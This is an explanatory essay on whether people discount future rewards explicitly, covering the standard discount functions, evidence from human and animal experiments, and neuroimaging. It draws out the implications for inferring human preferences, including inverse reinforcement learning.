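# Whether people discount the future explicitly, and what that means for inferring their preferences

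## What a discount function is, and the claim that people may not have one

People generally want good things soon, and will often accept less to avoid a wait. Economists and psychologists describe this tendency with a discount function: a rule D(t) giving the weight that a reward delayed by t receives relative to an immediate one. An immediate reward has a weight of 1, and the weight normally falls as the delay grows. Multiplying an amount of money by its weight gives its present value. If D is 0.625 at three days, then $60 in three days has a present value of $37.50, and a person who chooses by present value would rather have $40 now. (This assumes that the value of money rises in proportion to the sum, which is close enough for small amounts.)

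Such a function can fit a person's choices very well without showing how the person made them. The brain may work out a weight for delay and apply it to each reward, or it may do something quite different that happens to produce the same curve. This matters for inferring what people value from their choices, because many methods for doing so assume a discount function.

### Three discount functions

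The simplest form is exponential discounting, D(t) = γ^t, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. Each unit of delay removes the same fraction of the reward's remaining value. With γ = 0.9 per day, a reward loses a tenth of its remaining value each day.

Under hyperbolic discounting, D(t) = 1/(1 + kt), where k measures impatience. The proportional rate of loss at delay t, −D′(t)/D(t), is k/(1 + kt), which falls as the delay grows. For k = 0.2 per day, the rate is 20 percent a day at the start, 12.5 percent at three days and under 3 percent at thirty. Under exponential discounting, it is −ln γ at every delay. Laibson's *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997) uses a broader family, (1 + at)^(−b/a), which reduces to the simple hyperbola when a = b = k.

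That family is awkward to calculate with, so Laibson's model of saving uses quasi-hyperbolic discounting instead. This is exponential discounting with an extra one-time penalty β on everything that is not immediate, so the weights in successive periods are 1, βγ, βγ², βγ³ and so on. With the values Laibson plots, β = 0.6 and γ = 0.99, a reward loses about 41 percent of its value in the first period of delay and 1 percent in each later one. Phelps and Pollak had proposed the form in 1968 to describe altruism between generations. Laibson adopted it because it has the qualitative shape of the hyperbola and keeps most of the exponential's mathematical convenience. Those are good reasons for an economist to use it, but they are not evidence about what brains do.

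### A preference reversal

Suppose a person with k = 0.2 per day can have $50 today or $60 in three days. The $60 has a present value of 60/1.6 = $37.50, so the person prefers the $50. If both rewards are thirty days further off, the $50 is worth 50/7 = $7.14 and the $60 is worth 60/7.6 = $7.89, so the person prefers the $60. The two values are equal, at $16.67 each, when the $50 is ten days away. A month ahead, then, the person plans to wait for the $60, but switches to the $50 once it is less than ten days away. This switch from the larger, later reward to the smaller, sooner one as both get closer is called a preference reversal.

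| Discount function | $50 today against $60 in 3 days | $50 in 30 days against $60 in 33 days |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic, k = 0.2 per day | $50.00 against $37.50 | $7.14 against $7.89 |
| Exponential, γ = 0.855 per day | $50.00 against $37.50 | $0.45 against $0.34 |
| Quasi-hyperbolic, β = 0.6, γ = 0.99 per day | $50.00 against $34.93 | $22.19 against $25.84 |

The exponential and the hyperbola in the table give the same weight to a reward three days away, so under either one the chooser takes the $50 today. Their predictions differ when both rewards are delayed far enough. If the $50 is s days away and the $60 comes three days later, the chooser takes the $60 whenever D(s + 3)/D(s) exceeds 50/60, or about 0.833. For the exponential, this ratio is always γ³ = 0.625, so the chooser always takes the $50. For the hyperbola, the ratio starts at 0.625 and rises towards 1, passing 0.833 at ten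 days. The quasi-hyperbolic chooser switches to the $60 when both rewards are postponed by just one day, because the penalty β then applies to both and cancels out.

### Why only exponential discounting is time consistent

Economists call a ranking of dated rewards time consistent if it does not change just because time passes. Strotz (1956) showed in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* that only exponential discount functions give time-consistent rankings.

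The argument concerns a person with a fixed stock of goods to consume over some period, with no risk involved. Today the person weights the utility of consumption at each date by its distance from today and picks the plan with the greatest weighted total. In the best plan, the last unit consumed adds the same weighted utility at every date, since otherwise moving a unit from one date to another would raise the total. When the person reconsiders later, every remaining date is closer and so has a new weight. The old plan is still the best one only if the ratios between the remaining weights are unchanged. For that to be true whenever the person reconsiders, D must fall at a constant proportional rate, which means it must have the form γ^t. In Strotz's plainer version, the relative importance of 1957 and 1958 has to be the same in 1957 as it was in 1956.

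The proof rests on the assumption that the discount depends on how far off a date is, not on which date it is. Strotz's illustration is a glass of champagne on September 26. If the date matters because it is a birthday, its importance does not grow as it approaches, and no conflict between earlier and later selves need arise. The assumption also matters for interpreting a common experiment that applies a front-end delay, moving both rewards later by the same amount to check whether the choice changes. Economists call choices stationary if they do not change. As the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz explains, time consistency implies stationarity only if preferences are also invariant, meaning that someone who today prefers one delayed reward to another will have the same preference next month between the same rewards at the same delays.

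Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, ran experiments that could distinguish time consistency from stationarity, and some subjects had one without the other. At least half of the subjects were time consistent, but only three-quarters of those made stationary choices, and about half of the time-inconsistent subjects had stationary preferences. So when someone answers both questions on the same day and switches their choice once a front-end delay is added, that is weaker evidence than it looks that they will later go back on a plan.

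Strotz also noticed that people's behavior can hide their discount functions. People who foresee that they will change their minds may commit themselves in advance, or adopt only plans that they expect to keep. His examples of commitment were Christmas savings clubs with poor returns and his own choice to take a nine-month salary in twelve monthly payments. Strotz supposed, without offering data, that most people are born with discount functions that overweight the near future, and that parents and social pressure teach them to plan as if they discounted exponentially. If he was right, a person can behave like an exponential discounter while having a different discount function, and someone whose choices fit a hyperbola may likewise not have a hyperbolic one.

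### The claim that discounting is a surface pattern

In 2022 Quintin Pope and Alex Turner published an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for research on making AI systems act as people intend. Turner was then a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) summarises the essay's view that human values are "contextually activated influences on decision-making" formed by past reinforcement. In footnote 12, Pope and Turner raise the possibility that discounting arises only as a "superficial regularity" of human behaviour. They warn that a method for inferring people's preferences that assumes a fixed discount function would rely on a structure that may not exist. This warning applies most directly to inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from observed behaviour, given a model of how reward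 leads to action.

"Superficial" could mean more than one thing here, and the footnote's claim runs together possibilities that have different consequences.

The brain might compute a hyperbolic weight. Some signal would then represent 1/(1 + kt), other processes would multiply the size of the reward by it, and the result would determine the choice. In that case the hyperbola would describe the computation itself as well as the pattern of choices, and a method that assumes hyperbolic discounting would have at least the right form.

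Alternatively, the hyperbola might emerge from a combination of processes in the brain. For example, each process might discount exponentially at a different rate, and their average might look hyperbolic. People would still discount, in the sense that they would care less about later rewards. But k would summarize the mixture rather than correspond to a single quantity in the brain, and it could change whenever the mixture did.

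Or the brain might not discount for delay. A person might compare rewards by their size per hour of waiting, misjudge how long a delay is, or act on habits that nearby rewards trigger more strongly. A discount function could describe the resulting choices even though the person does not value later rewards less. An analyst who interpreted the fitted discount rate k as impatience would then attribute to the person an attitude they don't have.

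Economists had drawn a related distinction long before. *Time discounting and time preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002) reviewed three decades of research on choices over time and stressed the need to separate time preference from the many other considerations that affect such choices. That distinction concerns why people choose as they do, and the footnote adds a doubt about the mechanism. One can accept either point without the other, because a brain might have a real preference for sooner rewards and still contain no discount function.

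### A chess program that likes to bring its queen out

A story from the philosopher Daniel Dennett shows that behavior can follow a real and predictable pattern that isn't explicitly represented in the machinery producing it. Dennett heard the designer of one chess program say of a rival program, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because an opponent could usually count on chasing that queen around the board. But nothing in the rival program amounted to a statement that the queen should come out early.

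Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, first corrected the story by pointing out that reading a program's code may not reveal all its explicit goals, because a program can construct representations as it runs. A rule to deploy whichever piece has the highest rating doesn't mention queens, but if it applies early in the game, the running program will set up the explicit goal of deploying the queen. Similarly, the brain could compute a discount weight afresh at each choice without storing a formula, so the lack of a stored formula would prove little about whether people discount explicitly.

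Cummins described several ways a chess program could habitually bring its queen out early without ever forming the goal of doing so, even while running. The program might consider its lesser pieces first and turn to the queen only if no other move scores well enough. If its designer tuned the scoring to the aggressive play of the middle and end game, few opening moves will score well, and the search will reach the queen too soon. The cause may also lie partly in the program's opponents. If its tactics for controlling the centre are weak, good opponents might exploit them until only the queen can protect its knights. The habit could disappear against opponents who play differently. A hyperbolic pattern might likewise depend on the kinds of choices people face, and an experimenter could make it vanish by changing those choices, without changing anything in the person.

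Cummins also distinguished executing a rule from representing it. A chess program could contain the instruction to deploy the queen early and follow it every time, without having a representation of that rule that it could reason with or revise. Cummins compared this to a rubber band, which stretches when pulled without representing any rule about stretching. The test for explicit discounting therefore requires only that the brain represent the weight, the number that the equation 1/(1 + kt) gives for a particular delay, and use it in choosing. The brain need not represent the equation itself.

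### How to tell whether a weight is explicit

A reasonable standard has three parts: some variable in the brain carries information about the weight, later processing uses that information, and changing only that variable changes the choice. Each part has a counterpart in recent work on representation in brains and artificial neural networks. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes internal states that carry information, states that hold useful information in a format other processes could read, and states that the system actually uses.

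Carrying information is the easiest condition to meet. *Representation in large language models* (2025) defines it as mutual information, which means that knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other. So any brain signal that tracks delay also carries full information about the hyperbolic weight, since each delay corresponds to exactly one weight and vice versa. A researcher who reads the weight off a brain scan may therefore have found only a record of the delay.

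The brain can also contain information it doesn't use. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, a 2026 paper, cites research in which scientists could decode the category of a seen object from many parts of the human visual system, although only some of those signals predicted how people categorised it. To find out whether information is used, the paper recommends removing or changing it and observing what happens downstream. Baker and colleagues give the classic case of a monkey that watches a field of moving dots and judges their overall direction. Many parts of its nervous system may carry information about direction, but interventions on one area, the mediotemporal cortex, are known to influence the judgement.

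The same kind of test would work for discounting. Suppose a researcher found a signal that matched the weight 1/(1 + 0.2t). For $60 in three days, the signal would be 0.625, and the person would take $50 today instead. The $60 becomes the better option once its weight passes 0.833, the weight for a one-day delay. If the signal serves as a discount weight, pushing it above 0.833 should switch the choice to the $60, even though the person still sees the same sum and believes the wait is three days. If the choice does not change, the signal matched the weight without driving the choice. If the person now reports a shorter wait, the researcher has changed the perceived delay, not the weight. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) adds that a representation must be capable of being wrong. This experiment would produce such an error by giving a reward three days away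 the weight of one less than a day away.

No one can yet make such a clean change in a human brain because, as Baker and colleagues point out, stimulating or silencing nerve cells often affects whole regions. Researchers can sometimes learn what the brain uses by changing what the subject sees instead. Frogs that hunt worms responded the same way to cardboard cutouts with a worm's general shape and movement, which suggests that they rely only on the features that worms and cutouts share. Experiments on discounting can similarly vary how a delay is described, though a new description may change several things in the mind at once.

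Even when an intervention succeeds, there must be a limit on how freely the researcher can define the variable. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* discusses a 2025 theorem by Sutter and colleagues that, under fairly mild conditions, every neural network that solves a task implements every algorithm for it if there is no restriction on how one maps the network's activity onto the algorithm's steps. A researcher free to use any mapping could therefore find a hyperbolic weight in almost any system that chooses hyperbolically. A sensible safeguard is to test whether the variable predicts new cases. A weight identified from choices between $50 and $60 should also predict, without refitting, choices when the sums and delays change.

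## How closely human choices follow a hyperbolic curve

Economists got the hyperbolic curve from animal experiments. In 1974 the psychiatrist George Ainslie gave ten pigeons a key that delivered a little food at once if they pecked it, and more food a few seconds later if they did not. Most of the birds pecked it on nearly every trial. Ainslie then added an earlier key that stopped the original one from appearing, and three of the ten birds consistently pecked it. Unlike an exponential discounter, these three acted to get the larger reward while the smaller one was still some way off, but took the smaller one whenever they could have it immediately.

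James Mazur, a psychologist, went after the shape of the curve. In work published in 1987, pigeons chose between a short and a longer spell of access to grain, each after a delay. When a bird favoured the larger reward, the apparatus lengthened the wait for it. When the bird favoured the smaller one, the apparatus shortened that wait again, until the bird chose the two about equally often. If a small reward A₁ at delay t₁ and a large reward A₂ at delay t₂ have the same hyperbolic value, then

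t₂ = (A₂/A₁)t₁ + (A₂/A₁ − 1)/k.

If the small reward is delayed by one more second, the large one must therefore be delayed by more than one second to keep the two equally attractive. Under exponential discounting, the large reward's extra delay would be exactly one second, because only the time between the rewards matters. Mazur found slopes above 1 in pigeons. For the $50 and $60 in the earlier example, the slope would be 1.2.

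Ainslie came to believe that "the basic function by which all vertebrates devalue delayed events is hyperbolic", as quoted in *Four days later in Cincinnati* (Read, Frederick and Airoldi, 2012). Rubinstein (2003), in *“Economics and Psychology”?*, called the connection between pigeons' choices and people's tenuous, because an animal probably does not understand the choice as a person does. On this view, the case for the hyperbola in people has to rest on human data.

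### Imagined dollars and real bids

The best-known human data come from 1981, when the economist Richard Thaler asked subjects how much money they would want in a month, a year or ten years in place of $15 now. The median answers were $20, $50 and $100, which imply annual discount rates of 345, 120 and 19 percent with continuous compounding. Collins's *Exponential discounting anomalies* recounts a second series with delays of three months, one year and three years. The median answers were $30, $60 and $100, and the implied annual rate again fell steeply, from 277 to 63 percent.

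These answers rule out a single exponential, at least if the value of money rises in proportion to the sum. They do not lie on a single hyperbola either. We can see this by fitting each curve to the one-month answer alone and calculating its predictions for the longer delays.

| Delay | Median answer | Exponential fitted at one month | Hyperbola fitted at one month |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | $20 | $20 | $20 |
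| One year | $50 | $474 | $75 |
| Ten years | $100 | about $15 quadrillion | $615 |

The hyperbola does much better, but its ten-year prediction is still six times too high. To match all three answers, k would have to fall from 4 per year at one month to 2.3 at one year and 0.57 at ten. The broader family that Laibson used has two parameters, so its curve can bend more. Fitted to the first two answers, it predicts about $160 for the third.

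Comparisons between studies also fit the simple hyperbola imperfectly. Studies with longer horizons tend to find lower annual discount rates, but Collins reports that this relationship vanishes when one excludes studies with horizons of a year or less. Under a hyperbola with k = 4 per year, the rate would keep falling well after the first year, from 80 percent a year at one year to about 10 percent at ten. The published estimates look more like a steep early drop followed by a roughly constant rate, though they come from different people answering different questions.

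Thaler's subjects only imagined the money. In a study published in 1997, the psychologist Kris Kirby held auctions in which people bid for real sums that they would receive days or weeks later. The highest bidder won but paid only the second-highest bid. Under that rule, the best strategy is to bid exactly what the delayed sum is worth to you, since bidding lower risks losing a bargain and bidding higher risks overpaying. Each bid therefore directly measures the sum's present value to the bidder. Kirby found that bids fell with delay along a hyperbolic curve, and that for most individual bidders a hyperbola fitted better than an exponential.

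### How researchers estimate k

Each of Kirby's bids is an indifference point, an immediate amount V that a person values exactly as much as a larger amount A after a delay t. Under hyperbolic discounting, V = A/(1 + kt), so one indifference point is enough to calculate k = (A/V − 1)/t. If someone values $37.50 today as much as $60 in three days, then k = (1.6 − 1)/3 = 0.2 per day. In practice, researchers collect indifference points at several delays and find the k whose curve fits them best.

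More often they have only a list of choices, and people do not always choose the same way twice. The usual remedy is to let the probability of choosing the later reward depend on the difference between the two present values:

P(later) = 1/(1 + e^(−(V_later − V_sooner)/τ)),

where τ measures how noisy the choices are. If τ is $10, a person who values the later reward at $37.50 and can have $50 now will still wait about 22 percent of the time. The researcher then finds the k and τ that make the observed choices most probable.

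Lukinova, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Time preferences are reliable across time-horizons and verbal versus experiential tasks*, fitted a model of this kind to 32,707 choices by 63 students in Shanghai. Each choice was between four coins immediately and a larger number after a delay. In one task, the offers were written and the delays were in days. In another, the offers were also written, but the delays were in seconds and the students had to sit through them. A third task also used delays of seconds, but presented the later offer as a tone whose pitch represented the size of the reward and whose rhythm represented the wait.

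The model fitted the choices well, and the students kept roughly the same order of impatience from task to task. The share of later choices correlated at 0.71 between the two tasks with short waits, and at 0.49 between the written tasks with short and long waits. But k changed enormously between timescales, which was almost inevitable. A k of 0.01 per day is about 0.0000001 per second, and at that rate nobody would give up a coin to avoid a minute's wait. Anyone who is visibly impatient over seconds and also willing to wait a month must have a different k in each setting. So an estimate of k can be used to rank people by impatience, but its value does not carry over from one timescale to another.

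How closely choices fit the curve also depends on the method. *A systematic review of delay discounting among workers* (2026) found seven procedures for calculating indifference points or k in the few studies it covered.

A group's average answers can follow a hyperbolic curve even if many of its members do not discount that way. Halevy collected the shares of people whose impatience diminished with delay in earlier experiments, which ranged from 17 percent to 54 percent. Another study, which allowed for a mixture of types, attributed 41 percent of responses to quasi-hyperbolic discounting. On these figures, declining impatience is common, but it describes a large minority at least as often as a majority.

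### What a single discount function cannot accommodate

In *The globalizability of temporal discounting* (2022), Ruggeri, Panin and colleagues gave 13,629 people in 61 countries a standard set of hypothetical choices. In the American version, the first choice was between $500 immediately and $550 in a year. The delayed sum then rose to $600 and then $750 if participants kept taking the $500, or fell to $510 and then $505 if they kept choosing to wait. The researchers scored each person from 0 (completely patient) to 19 (completely impatient), and national averages ranged from 7.1 in Japan to 14.1 in Argentina. Differences between countries never explained more than a fifth of the variation in scores.

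Discounting is therefore very widespread, but we can infer little about the shape of the curve from these scores, because the baseline questions all used the same twelve-month delay. The scores also reflect people's expectations as well as their impatience. People living with severe inflation strongly preferred immediate gains, which is sensible when next year's money will buy less.

Ruggeri and colleagues also looked for choices that a standard discounting model cannot explain, and 54 percent of participants made at least one. One such pattern is the magnitude effect, in which people discount large sums less steeply than small ones. A person might take $500 now over $550 in a year, but wait for $5,500 in a year instead of taking $5,000 now. The ratio of the two sums is the same, so a discount function applied to raw amounts predicts the same choice both times. About 14 percent of participants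 chose this way. The effect also appears with real payments. Students in Halevy's study wanted on average about $103.70 in a week to give up $100 today, a premium of 3.7 percent, but $10.59 to give up $10, a premium of 5.9 percent.

A single discount function D(t) can still account for the magnitude effect if what people discount is v(A), the satisfaction that a sum brings, and v grows proportionally faster between $5,000 and $5,500 than between $500 and $550. Every k estimated from raw dollars would then be suspect. But the shape of v may not explain the whole effect. Anvari, Verdeş and Marchiori found in *Percent framing attenuates the magnitude effect in a preference-matching task* that the effect weakens when the premium for waiting appears as a percentage, although the sums, and so their v, stay the same.

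Subadditivity, where people discount more over the same stretch of time when it is split into shorter intervals, is more damaging because no choice of v or D(t) can account for it. Suppose a year's delay multiplies value by 0.8, whether the year starts now or a year from now. Any discount function must then give a two-year delay a weight of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. A subadditive chooser who considers the two years as a single interval gives them a higher weight, say 0.7.

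Daniel Read, a behavioural scientist, pointed out in 2001 that this could produce Thaler's result without any decline in impatience. The chooser in the example loses 20 percent of value per year when each year is judged separately, but the answer for the full two years implies a loss of only 16 percent a year. An experimenter who compares a one-year delay with a two-year delay will therefore report that the rate is falling. All of Thaler's questions measured delays from the present, so a later date always meant a longer interval. In three experiments that separated the length of an interval from how far in the future it was, Read found strong subadditivity and no evidence of declining impatience. The effect was less common in the 61-country study, where 10.7 percent of participants met a strict criterion for it, but it appeared in every country, ranging from 2.7 percent of the sample in Lebanon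 to 20.7 percent in New Zealand.

The wording of an offer can change the discount rate even when the sums and dates stay the same. People discount less when an offer gives the date of the reward than when it gives the length of the wait. Bröder and Krauß (2026), in *Nailing down the perceptual explanation of the date/delay effect in temporal discounting*, list this among the anomalies that are hard to reconcile with rational principles. The delay t is the same under both wordings, so a discount function D(t) must give the same value for both. To account for the effect, the function would at a minimum have to use the perceived delay instead of the actual one.

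Frederick and colleagues found "spectacular variation" in estimates of discount rates, both across and within studies. They attributed this partly to differences in method and partly to the assumption that one rate can represent everything that matters in choices over time. They noted that people who depart from the standard model do not generally regard their choices as mistakes.

### Money and effort

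The date of a payment is a poor guide to when anyone will enjoy it, because a person who receives $50 today can spend it later, and a person who will receive $60 on Friday may be able to borrow until then. Work has to happen at a particular time, so Ned Augenblick, Muriel Niederle and Charles Sprenger compared choices about work with choices about money in a 2015 experiment. They found significant present bias for work, meaning an extra reluctance to work now rather than later, but none for money. A 2021 meta-analysis by Imai and colleagues found a similar difference across studies that asked people to divide money or work between dates.

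Halevy objected that participants in the 2015 comparison made their first decisions about work in the laboratory and the later ones online, so something besides the passage of time had changed. This objection does not apply to the experiment in *Estimating present bias and sophistication over effort and money* (Cerrone, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026), which took place entirely online. On each of three consecutive days, participants decided how many strings of characters to transcribe that day and on later days, at several rates of pay. They received all their pay on the third day, so it was in the future when they made decisions on the first two days and practically immediate on the third. This allowed the researchers to estimate a separate β for money and for effort.

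The 80 people in the main analysis assigned 14 percent more tasks to future days than to the present one. The estimates of β ranged from 0.70 to 0.79 for effort and from 0.95 to 1.09 for money, where 1 means no bias. The money average combines 41 people who leaned towards the present with 39 who leaned towards the future. It is also imprecise, with a margin of error of about 2.6 tasks either way, compared with an effort effect of 4.2 tasks. Participants earned only about 35 pence a day from the tasks, so they had little reason to be impatient for the money.

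These figures may understate present bias over effort. Experimenters often collect many decisions and carry out one at random, as Cerrone and colleagues did, to give people a reason to answer carefully. Each decision to work now therefore has only a small chance of taking effect. In Reddinger (2025), workers divided 30 to 50 minutes of tasks between two weeks, choosing once two days ahead and once when the work was imminent. Present bias was far greater when the choice was certain to take effect.

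The evidence that deadlines help people who procrastinate has become weaker. People who know they will put off work should benefit from deadlines that stop them, and a much-cited 2002 study by Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch reported that evenly spaced deadlines improved performance. Hyndman and Bisin (2025), in *Replication of “Procrastination, Deadlines, And Performance”*, repeated one of its experiments and found that changing the deadlines had a negligible effect on all three measures of performance. Deadlines can fail for other reasons, so this result is not evidence against present bias over effort, but it removes one popular demonstration of it.

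### Three tests that are easy to confuse

Researchers have described different kinds of experiments as tests of hyperbolic discounting. Thaler varied the length of the wait but always started it immediately. Tests with a front-end delay postpone both rewards by the same amount. A longitudinal experiment offers a person the same two dated rewards twice, first well ahead of time and again when the sooner one is due.

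| Test | What a hyperbola predicts | What else can produce the result |
|---|---|---|
| Shape of the curve at one sitting | The annual rate falls as the wait grows | Subadditivity |
| Front-end delay | More people wait when both rewards are distant | Doubt that any delayed reward will arrive; dates that matter for their own sake |
| Following the same person | More people switch to the sooner reward than away from it | A new need for money; a first choice that did not count |

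Front-end delays can have large effects. In a 1995 experiment by Gideon Keren and Peter Roelofsma, which Read and colleagues describe, 82 percent of people preferred the smaller sum when they could have it immediately and the larger one came four weeks later. Only 37 percent preferred it when it was 26 weeks away. In a recent study in rural China, *Scarcity, cognition, and health decision-making* (2026), participants chose between money today and money in one month, and then between money in six months and money in seven. In Yunnan province, about half of the participants with consistent answers took the sooner sum in the first choice and the later sum in the second. About 40 percent did the same when the choices involved health outcomes, so the contrast between money and effort does not extend to every non-monetary outcome.

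None of these people would have to go back on a plan. Read and colleagues compare the immediate sum to cash and every delayed sum to a post-dated cheque. It makes sense to take the cash if you doubt the cheques, and to take the larger of two cheques if you doubt both about equally. If the sooner cheque proves good after 26 weeks, the later one probably will too, so there is no reason to change your mind.

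Read and colleagues' first experiment shows that the same people can choose the sooner sum more often when it is due within a day, yet not shift towards it overall as distant payments come due. Over four Tuesdays, 128 respondents chose between sums such as £20 within a day and £21 a week later. On the first Tuesday, 47 percent took the sooner sum when it was due within a day, but only 38 or 39 percent did when both sums were further away, which is the usual front-end effect. If this effect reflected a hyperbola, the proportion choosing the sooner sum in those distant pairs should have risen towards 47 percent as each pair came due, but it was 41, 37 and 39 percent. Between their first and final choices, respondents switched towards the sooner sum 44 times and away from it 42 times.

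In the second experiment, they tried to make the immediate reward more tempting. They asked 201 Americans to choose between a $20 gift certificate in three weeks and a $21 certificate in five. Three weeks later, they unexpectedly let participants choose again, and the researchers took turns sleeping so that anyone who wanted the $20 certificate would have it within the hour. Nineteen people switched to the sooner certificate and twenty switched to the later one. One person who switched to the sooner certificate explained that she had realised her husband's birthday was coming up. She switched because her circumstances had changed, with no evident role for a discount function.

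Earlier longitudinal studies had found large effects in opposite directions. Ainslie and Haendel (1983) offered patients in a substance abuse programme a small sum on Friday or 25 percent more the following Monday, and let them revise their choice when Friday came. Sayman and Öncüler (2009) ran a similar experiment with business students. Read and van Leeuwen (1998) had people choose between fruit and junk food a week ahead and again just before eating.

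| Study | Reward | Switches to the sooner or more tempting option | Switches away from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ainslie and Haendel | Money | 26 | 4 |
| Read and van Leeuwen | Snacks | 70 | 5 |
| Sayman and Öncüler | Money | 29 | 66 |
| Read and colleagues, first experiment | Mostly gift certificates | 44 | 42 |
| Read and colleagues, second experiment | Gift certificates | 19 | 20 |
| Halevy, main experiment | $100 | 37 | 24 |
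| Halevy, second version | $100 | 22 | 12 |

The patients may have known that their first choice would not bind them, and both they and the business students could discuss their choices with peers. The snack result is the most lopsided, but food differs from money in more than timing, because someone about to eat can see and smell the chocolate. Read and colleagues suggest that this arousal, which has no necessary connection with delay, may explain why people change their minds.

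Halevy's experiment had the advantage of asking each student all three relevant questions: whether they preferred $100 now or more in a week, which they preferred if the same trade was four weeks ahead (five in the second version), and which they preferred when that later trade came due. The main analysis covers 117 students and the second version 59. Neither imbalance in the table is statistically significant on its own. Combined, though, there were 59 switches towards the sooner payment and 36 away from it, a difference that would be unlikely to arise by chance, so there may well be a modest tendency towards impatience.

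Hyperbolic discounting is not the obvious explanation for students becoming less patient. Of the 37 in the main experiment who did, 18 had refused every delayed offer in at least one of the lists that included an immediate payment. Halevy suggests that such students were short of cash that week. Hyperbolic discounting would also have produced a front-end effect, but about half of the time-inconsistent students had shown none.

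Defenders of the hyperbola suggest that people may have remembered their first answer and stuck to it, but many did switch, and in Read and colleagues' experiments they switched equally in both directions. Another defence is that education may hide the hyperbola, as Strotz supposed, so that it shows only when people are not calculating, as Ainslie suggested. This is possible, and the effort experiments give it some support, but it also makes the theory hard to refute with the kind of reward that most studies have used.

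### What a fitted curve leaves open

Lukinova and colleagues could summarise some 500 choices by each student with one fitted k per task and a measure of noise. The ranking of students by patience was consistent across quite different tasks, and it was equally consistent when they fitted an exponential instead. So k can be a useful measure of how impatient someone is relative to other people, even if the hyperbola is the wrong curve.

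A person can make exactly the same choices as a hyperbolic discounter through a quite different process. Suppose they rank rewards by amount divided by total time, A/(c + t), where t is the delay and c is a fixed time that every choice takes. This ranking is identical to that of a hyperbolic discounter with k = 1/c, so no set of choices between delayed sums could distinguish the two processes. People have even produced hyperbola-like curves in valuation tasks that involve no delay.

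Response times can also help show how people make these choices. *A large-scale dataset of choice and response-time data in intertemporal choice* (2026) notes that psychological models of these decisions have rarely been tested against anything except the choices, and argues for using response times too. Someone who calculates two present values should hesitate most when those values are close, regardless of the sums and delays involved. If people instead compare the sums with each other and the delays with each other, without calculating present values, their hesitation should depend on those two differences.

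## Discounting as a quantity the brain computes

A person who calculates the present value of the earlier offer, $60 in three days, must find the weight, 0.625, multiply $60 by it to get $37.50, and compare that with the other option. *The date/delay effect in intertemporal choice* describes a model of this general kind by Frost and McNaughton. In the model, five brain systems take in the sensory information, draw on memory to work out the gains, compute a subjective value for each option, compare the options and produce a response.

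Many researchers take the value stage literally. *The Emerging Standard Neurobiological Model of Decision Making* (2015) explains their argument that people who choose consistently do so because their brains encode subjective value in nerve impulses per second. If so, the $37.50 corresponds to a firing rate somewhere in the brain. Finding that rate would not show how the brain arrived at it. Explicit discounting is the further hypothesis that the calculation included a weight for the delay.

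### Ainslie's argument from competition

Ainslie (2017) makes the broadest case that hyperbolic discounting is a basic property of reward. Ainslie defines reward as whatever makes the behaviour it follows more likely to recur, and holds that behaviours compete for selection according to the hyperbolically discounted reward a person expects from them. Psychologists have also blamed impulsive choices on faulty reasoning, conditioned urges, habit, cravings that have become separate from pleasure, and learned rewards that poorly predict what follows. Ainslie argues that hyperbolic discounting underlies all five. Habit alone, for instance, explains addiction poorly, because people with addictions have to plan flexibly to keep getting drugs in a hostile society.

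The main argument for a single process is that any two behaviours that can replace each other must compete on some common basis. Betting on a poker hand and voting for a candidate may never compete directly, but someone may have to choose between going to the game and going to the polling place. Such links connect every choice to every other, so Ainslie concludes that the brain must be able to rate them all on one scale.

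The hyperbola itself has its roots in a law about how animals divide their behaviour. *A framework for uniting space and time in the mind and brain* traces the first formal treatment of discounting to the psychologist Richard Herrnstein's matching law,

B₁/B₂ = R₁/R₂,

where B₁ and B₂ are the amounts of behaviour that an animal devotes to two options and R₁ and R₂ are the rates at which those options pay off. If a shorter delay works like a higher rate, the pull of a reward A is proportional to A/t, so doubling the delay halves the pull. That formula gives an immediate reward infinite value. Adding a constant to the denominator solves the problem and produces the familiar A/(1 + kt).

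Ainslie's position could be correct even if no part of the brain represents the number 0.625. It concerns which behaviour prevails, and past reinforcement might strengthen behaviours in a way that favours quick rewards without any calculation at the moment of choice. Researchers have to study the brain to find out whether such a calculation occurs.

### Two systems or one

*How Costs Influence Decision Values for Mixed Outcomes* describes a study published in 2004 by Samuel McClure, David Laibson, George Loewenstein and Jonathan Cohen as the first neuroimaging study of choices over time. The researchers scanned 14 people with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity. During the scans, participants chose between sums of $5 to $40, available at dates from the same day to six weeks later. Each participant received what they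 had chosen in one randomly selected trial.

Several regions closely linked to the dopamine system, including the ventral striatum and the medial prefrontal cortex, were more active when one of the options was money that day. Parts of the lateral prefrontal and parietal cortex were equally active whatever the delays, and more active when the choice was difficult. When people turned down money that day for a larger sum later, the second group was more active than the first. The researchers concluded that the quasi-hyperbolic function had a physical basis, with one system placing the special weight on immediate rewards (the β) and another steadily discounting later ones.

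In *Neuroeconomic Studies of Impulsivity*, Glimcher, Kable and Louie (2007) pointed out that a single system would produce the same contrast. An immediate reward is worth more than the same reward later, so a region that tracks discounted value will be more active when an immediate reward is on offer. McClure and colleagues had anticipated this objection and statistically removed the effect of value from their data. But they calculated value with a constant discount rate of 7.5 percent a week. If people give immediate rewards more weight than a constant rate implies, the effect of that extra weight remains in the data and would look like a separate system's activity.

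A better test is whether different brain regions discount at different rates. Glimcher and colleagues had 10 people make 576 to 720 choices each between $20 immediately and a larger sum after a delay of six hours to six months. They paid out several choices from each paid session by loading money onto a debit card at the promised time. They then fitted a curve to each participant's indifference points at six delays. A hyperbola fitted better than an exponential, and k differed more than tenfold between the most and least patient participants.

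During scanning, activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, the ventral striatum and the posterior cingulate cortex rose and fell with the discounted value the researchers had calculated for each participant. No steeper or shallower discount curve matched the activity better, and discounting was no faster in any one of the three regions than in the others. These are mostly the regions that McClure and colleagues had assigned to the impatient system, so the result is strong evidence against their interpretation.

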